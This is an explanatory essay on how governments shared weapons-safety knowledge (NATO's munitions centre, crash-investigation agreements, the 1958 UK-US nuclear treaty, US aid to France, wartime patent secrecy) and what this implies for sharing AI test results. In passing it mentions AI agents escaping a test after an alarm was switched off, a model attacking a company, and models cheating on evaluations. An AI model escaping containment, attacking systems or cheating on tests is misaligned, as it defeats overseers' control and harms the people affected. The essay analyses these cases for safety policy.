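Governments shared safety knowledge about secret weapons decades before frontier AI models existed. NATO countries pool test results on explosives and follow common rules for investigating aircraft crashes. The United States has shared nuclear safety knowledge with Britain and France, and even gave the Soviet Union some general advice. During the Second World War, the US government also kept about 11,200 inventions secret, and an economist has since measured some of the harm this did.

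### The munitions safety centre

The Munitions Safety Information Analysis Center (MSIAC) is a NATO office in Brussels that helps countries stop their munitions from going off by accident. Much of its work concerns "insensitive munitions", which react less violently than ordinary ones to fire, bullets or flying fragments.

MSIAC's member countries pay for it and decide what it works on. *MSIAC* (Sharp and Pope, 2018) lists 14 members, including Australia and South Korea, which are outside NATO, and Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined. In the mid-1990s, larger members of the centre's predecessor, such as France, Britain and the United States, paid two shares each and the others paid one, according to *NATO Insensitive Munitions Information Center (NIMIC) formed*. The predecessor had ten members, so if only those three paid double, the United States contributed about 15% of the total.

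MSIAC says on its website that its services are free to government, industry and academia in the member countries. Users need approval from a designated official in their own country. By 2018 the staff had answered more than 2,700 questions, or roughly 100 a year. One was about how well a Bradley armoured vehicle would survive a rocket-propelled grenade attack.

Suppose a Norwegian engineer finds cracks in stored rocket propellant. She sends in a question, and one of the centre's six technical specialists searches a collection of 157,000 documents, asks contacts in other countries and replies. She can also search about 21,000 of the documents herself, subject to her access permissions. If engineers in Spain and Canada ask about similar cracks that year, the specialists will notice a pattern that no single country would have seen, and may propose a workshop or a new standard.

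The centre also keeps databases of test results. One records how munitions reacted to fire, impacts and other threats, and another covers more than 1,300 explosive and propellant mixtures. Countries can use the accident records, however, only if they contribute their own. In 2018, after more than 25 years of working together, six countries did so, fewer than half the members, and a seventh was about to join. An AI accident register with the same condition would therefore probably start small.

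MSIAC avoids most disclosure problems by keeping its main collection unclassified, though not fully public. By 2018 the centre had written 190 open reports and 220 for member countries only, and it controls access to its secure website person by person. The member-only reports resemble the middle tier that the Canadian AI institute has proposed for trusted governments. MSIAC is good evidence that such a tier can work without a treaty on classified information, at least for material that governments are willing to leave unclassified.

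The centre is less useful as a guide to protecting companies' secrets. Manufacturers can use it, but Sharp and Pope describe no special procedure for a company that fears a competitor will learn why its propellant failed. AI testing institutes would need such a procedure to keep developers' cooperation.

Judging by what it has published, the network of AI institutes has no permanent help desk or pooled accident records like MSIAC's. It could set up a help desk cheaply, since MSIAC needs only six specialists, far fewer than Britain's AISI employs.

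A pooled database of test scores would be harder to build for AI, because munitions testers have more detailed common standards. NATO has standard tests for heating a munition slowly and for hitting it with a fragment, though in 2018 MSIAC was helping to revise the slow-heating test and expected the heating rate to change. AI testers have many more settings to agree on. A database that recorded only scores would also hide software differences like the one behind Singapore's low maths score. Test results for an explosive stay useful for as long as armies store it, but a developer may replace an AI model within months.

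### Aircraft crashes: finding causes without blame

NATO's standardization agreement *STANAG 3531* (2013) sets common procedures for investigating and reporting accidents that involve the aircraft, property or personnel of two or more countries. It also applies to missiles and drones. NATO has since replaced that edition with one dated 2021. The arrangement dates from 1980 or earlier, since the U.S. Army's *Army Regulation 385–42* (1980) explains how American investigators should carry it out.

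NATO adopted the agreement from an air standard among the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to the Naval Safety Command's *Safety Investigations with Foreign Partners*. A rule that five close allies wrote for themselves thus spread to a much larger alliance. It presumably helped that explaining how to investigate a crash reveals very little about the aircraft.

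In a hypothetical example, an American jet and a Danish jet collide over Denmark. The two countries can investigate together, but the agreement also gives each the right to conduct its own investigation on request. The Naval Safety Command says this right is essential to the Americans because Pentagon guidance forbids sharing "privileged" safety information with foreign countries without very stringent agreements. Privileged information includes what witnesses say under a promise of confidentiality.

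Suppose the American pilot admits that he skipped a check of his altimeter. The American investigators can withhold his statement and still tell the Danes that the altimeter was set wrongly and that a cockpit warning would have caught it. The Danes need those findings, but not the pilot's statement, to prevent another collision.

Pilots are more likely to admit mistakes if the admission won't end their careers, so safety investigators try not to assign blame. Under an earlier issue of the UK government's *Regulatory Article 1420*, British inquiry panels were to avoid doing so explicitly. The US Air Force conducts safety investigations and "accident investigations" under separate instructions. Those for accident investigations, in *AFI51-307* (2020), cover the release of information to relatives, Congress and the media. The public gets an account of the crash, and safety investigators don't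 have to hand over what witnesses told them in confidence.

Keeping the inquiries apart can prevent even agencies of the same government from fully combining their work. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004) concluded that a joint military and civil investigation with shared responsibility was "not possible", because the agencies had different policies on witnesses, analysis and release.

The agreement also leaves a lot to each country's usual practice. Britain could join investigations of foreign military crashes on its soil but usually chose not to. In 1993 a British defence minister told Parliament that a foreign air force would normally be allowed to investigate its own crash in Britain unless British agencies were involved (Hansard 1993). The ministry did not keep a complete list of such crashes.

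When countries exchange findings, they need to have recorded the same things. NATO's *AAMedP-1.7*, a standard for the medical side of crash investigations, lists essential points that every country should cover so that the information is comparable. The AI institutes' 2026 guidance on keeping logs and settings serves a similar purpose for tests, but there is no public equivalent for AI accidents.

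Investigations of AI accidents mostly don't separate learning about safety from assigning blame. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports and can also fine the developer that sends them. Public accounts of the American reporting rule of October 2026 don't mention a protected safety inquiry. METR's investigation at OpenAI was closer to the aviation model, since METR looked for causes and can't punish anyone, but it depended on an agreement with one company. If an engineer had switched off an alarm before the agents escaped, she would have good reason not to tell a regulator. Under rules like the air forces', investigators could tell other testers that the alarm was off without sharing her name or statement.

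Even if witnesses were promised confidentiality, investigators would still have to remove dangerous technical details from their reports under the ordinary secrecy rules. For example, a report that blames nobody could still explain how to break into a hospital.

Aircraft crashes and AI incidents also differ in who holds the evidence. The Danes have the wreckage when an American jet crashes in Denmark. If an American model attacks a Danish company, they may have records of the attack, but the developer has the model and the logs of its reasoning. A right to investigate independently is much less useful without access to those. AISI's accident in July 2026 was an exception, because the British institute ran the test and had its own records of what the American models did.

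### The 1958 agreement between Britain and the United States

The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 lets Britain and the United States send each other classified information about nuclear weapons when this is necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop and build them (United Nations, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy*, 1959). It also covers defence plans, training, military reactors and assessments of what enemies could do with their weapons.

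American law limited what the United States could share with Britain. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the amended Atomic Energy Act still barred the transfer of complete weapons and manufactured nuclear components, as Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy* (1958) records. Britain therefore had to make its own warheads, though it could receive the knowledge.

The agreement mentions "safety features" only for a submarine reactor that the United States was to sell to Britain. Warhead safety has no article of its own and presumably falls under the clause on design. Safety and design are hard to separate, because a British engineer who wants to know why an American warhead won't detonate in a fire has to learn which explosives it contains and how they are arranged. In a 2004 memorandum that the Acronym Institute reproduces, the British government described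 safety as central to looking after its warheads and said the United States couldn't share nuclear technology with Britain without the agreement.

Several of its terms would suit AI evaluations.

- The sender decides. Each country shares only if it judges that doing so will help its own defence without "unreasonable risk". Even this treaty gives neither side a right to a particular document.
- The two governments keep agreed classification policies, so they don't have to argue about what is secret each time they exchange something.
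- Originator control applies, but with one useful exception. If the United States tells Britain that it has already given France the same information, Britain may discuss it with France too.
- Neither government can end the exchange of information overnight. On its own, it must give a year's notice, and the exchange then stops only at the end of the first ten years or of a later five-year term.

Britain's AISI had no such notice period in September 2026, when a request from one White House office was apparently enough to interrupt its access to Anthropic's models. Under the 1958 terms, American officials could still have withheld a particular report, but they would have had to wait years to end the sharing arrangement.

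The 1958 agreement doesn't transfer neatly to AI, mainly because ownership is different. The two governments controlled the secrets they were exchanging. A similar treaty today could cover the NSA's benchmark and its results, which the US government owns, but the government couldn't promise access to an unreleased model that belongs to Anthropic.

Britain also had more to offer then than it does in AI today, when it has few developers of frontier models. According to the preamble, both countries had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons.

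The recipient may use the information only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest, unless both agree to civil uses. This would be a bad restriction to copy for AI, because a finding about a dangerous model may matter most to hospitals and water companies.

### American help for France

France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 but had no equivalent of the British agreement. Its 1961 agreement with the United States resembled those of West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, as the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard that year. The US government also opposed the French weapons programme for most of the 1960s.

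President Nixon secretly reversed that policy in 1970, after meeting President Pompidou. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, the White House approved advice on operational safety procedures and some help with missiles. Officials disagreed more about the missile help than about the safety advice.

Rogers (1971), in *Military Relations with France*, passed on a Pentagon letter that set out which procedures and systems the two sides could discuss in the safety talks. They could not exchange Restricted Data, the American legal category that includes weapon designs, or Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of the weapons. American officials could talk, within limits, about how crews should handle a warhead, but not about how to build a safer one. Eliot (1971), in *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Hearings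 on Projected Nuclear Safety Talks*, reported that most committee members supported the exchange at a congressional hearing on what France could be told.

In *Nuclear Safety Talks with France*, Cotter (1974) told a colleague that the talks were still mostly about safety and that the French mainly wanted more operational help. A presidential order later extended the talks to underground testing, including ways of containing the explosion. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* gives the purposes as making French underground tests safer and persuading France to stop testing in the atmosphere. An end to atmospheric testing would also benefit countries that had no part in the talks. In 1985 the two governments amended the 1961 agreement to allow exchanges of some classified information on safety, security and reliability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.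 Shared A-Secrets With France*.

American help to France may have gone beyond procedures and into designs. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman reported that American officials had given the French "negative guidance", telling French designers whether they were on the right track without handing over any designs. The documents the Wilson Center collected only partly confirm this. They show that in 1973 the French defence minister asked for such guidance on a warhead's trigger, and that in 1975 an American official told the French that the law was an obstacle. They don't show whether or when American officials gave the guidance. The US government maintained that its cooperation had always complied with the law.

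Negative guidance is easy to give in AI testing too. Suppose a French tester lists five ways in which a model might break into a power station, and an NSA official says that four aren't worth pursuing. The official hasn't disclosed a classified result, but the French now know to focus on the fifth. This could be an easy way to warn an ally, or a leak if nobody authorised it.

The French case also shows that safety help can serve other aims. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to give the French a little help at a time to "whet their appetites", and hoped to use nuclear aid to keep Western Europe from uniting against the United States. He was mainly thinking of help with weapons, but an ally that depends on one supplier for safety knowledge could be treated the same way. This makes it reasonable for European officials to be uneasy, as they are, about relying on American agencies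 to tell them when encryption has been broken.

### How much does a safety technique reveal?

Countries share some safety knowledge even with enemies and withhold the rest. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the choice depends partly on how much explaining a safety technique would reveal about the weapon.

The standard example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a warhead. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the general idea. They lost little, since a Soviet engineer could understand the lock's purpose without seeing an American warhead. The United States was also safer if no rogue Soviet officer could launch a weapon.

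That kind of help is soon limited by secrecy, because more advanced safety systems are part of the warhead itself and explaining them properly means discussing its design. Engineers also need to work together for some time to pass on know-how that isn't in any manual. The United States could do this with Britain under the 1958 agreement, but it had no such agreement with the Soviet Union and no wish to improve Soviet weapons.

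AI safety knowledge varies in the same way. Advice to watch AI agents live during a test is like the coded lock, because a tester can follow it without learning how to make a model more dangerous. Most of what AISI published about its accident in July 2026 was like this. Techniques for getting the best hacking performance out of a model are more like the internals of a warhead, because they also help attackers. The NNSA's warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier fall in between, because they draw on weapons secrets without stating them.

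Many AI evaluations are harder to share than safety devices. Engineers can describe a weapon's lock without revealing the weapon's power, but an evaluation of dangerous capabilities directly measures what a model can do. Institutes can still share the parts of an evaluation that don't reveal those capabilities, such as how to contain a model during a test and how to tell whether it is cheating.

Sharing also depends on relations between countries, not only on the nature of the technique. About ten years ago, China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still meet there unofficially, most recently in July 2026.

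The official channel ended because the politics had changed, even though guarding nuclear material was still a low-risk subject that revealed no more than before.

### Wartime patents and the cost of secrecy

The 1958 agreement also requires both governments to issue secrecy orders for patent applications that draw on exchanged secrets. The United States had used such orders on a very large scale during the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied how they affected later invention.

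From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent. It issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 wartime applications. Their subjects included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it early. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. Officials who mark documents NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) have a similar incentive to choose secrecy today.

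Gross couldn't just compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy. He compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, and then checked whether the gap depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. The government cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months.

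Secrecy seems to have temporarily reduced follow-up work on patents by inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940. Gross found no such pattern for patents that officials had reviewed but left open, which suggests that secrecy caused the gap. The gap came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then it faded.

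Firms also shifted their patenting away from fields where their applications had been made secret. A firm that had all of its wartime applications in a field made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s, relative to its pre-war record, than a firm that had almost none made secret. The effect was larger for small firms and lasted until at least 1960. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, which wouldn't appear in patent records.

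The orders also appear to have kept the inventions from the public. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only once the orders ended. This is decent evidence of secrecy, though foreign spies could still have learned of the inventions.

Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later citations of government contractors' patents, possibly because contractors could ask permission to show secret inventions to other trusted people. This result may matter most for AI. If the NSA's benchmark works similarly, the agency and its trusted partners could keep learning from the results while independent researchers and smaller companies fall behind, and allies could end up in either group.

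The study can't show how secrecy affects safety, because Gross counted patents and citations rather than accidents and has no separate results for safety devices. Follow-up inventions also aren't always good for safety, and secrecy about a dangerous technology may be intended to slow them. Gross couldn't establish how secrecy affected invention as a whole, and some early follow-up work is missing because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947.

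Secrecy delayed the average affected patent from 1940 by about two and a half years. In that time, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete would double about six times at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026. A test result kept secret for that long would mostly describe models that nobody used any more.

The wartime programme included a general release of secret inventions, which the classified AI benchmark appears to lack. In August 1945 officials gave the agencies 90 days to list the inventions that had to stay secret, and everything else became free to publish. Fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. The peacetime law of 1951 kept part of this approach by making each order expire after a year unless an agency renewed it. For AI test results, the government could replace the usual ten-year default with a much shorter period,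 such as six months after a model's release, and require the NSA to name any results it wanted to keep secret for longer.
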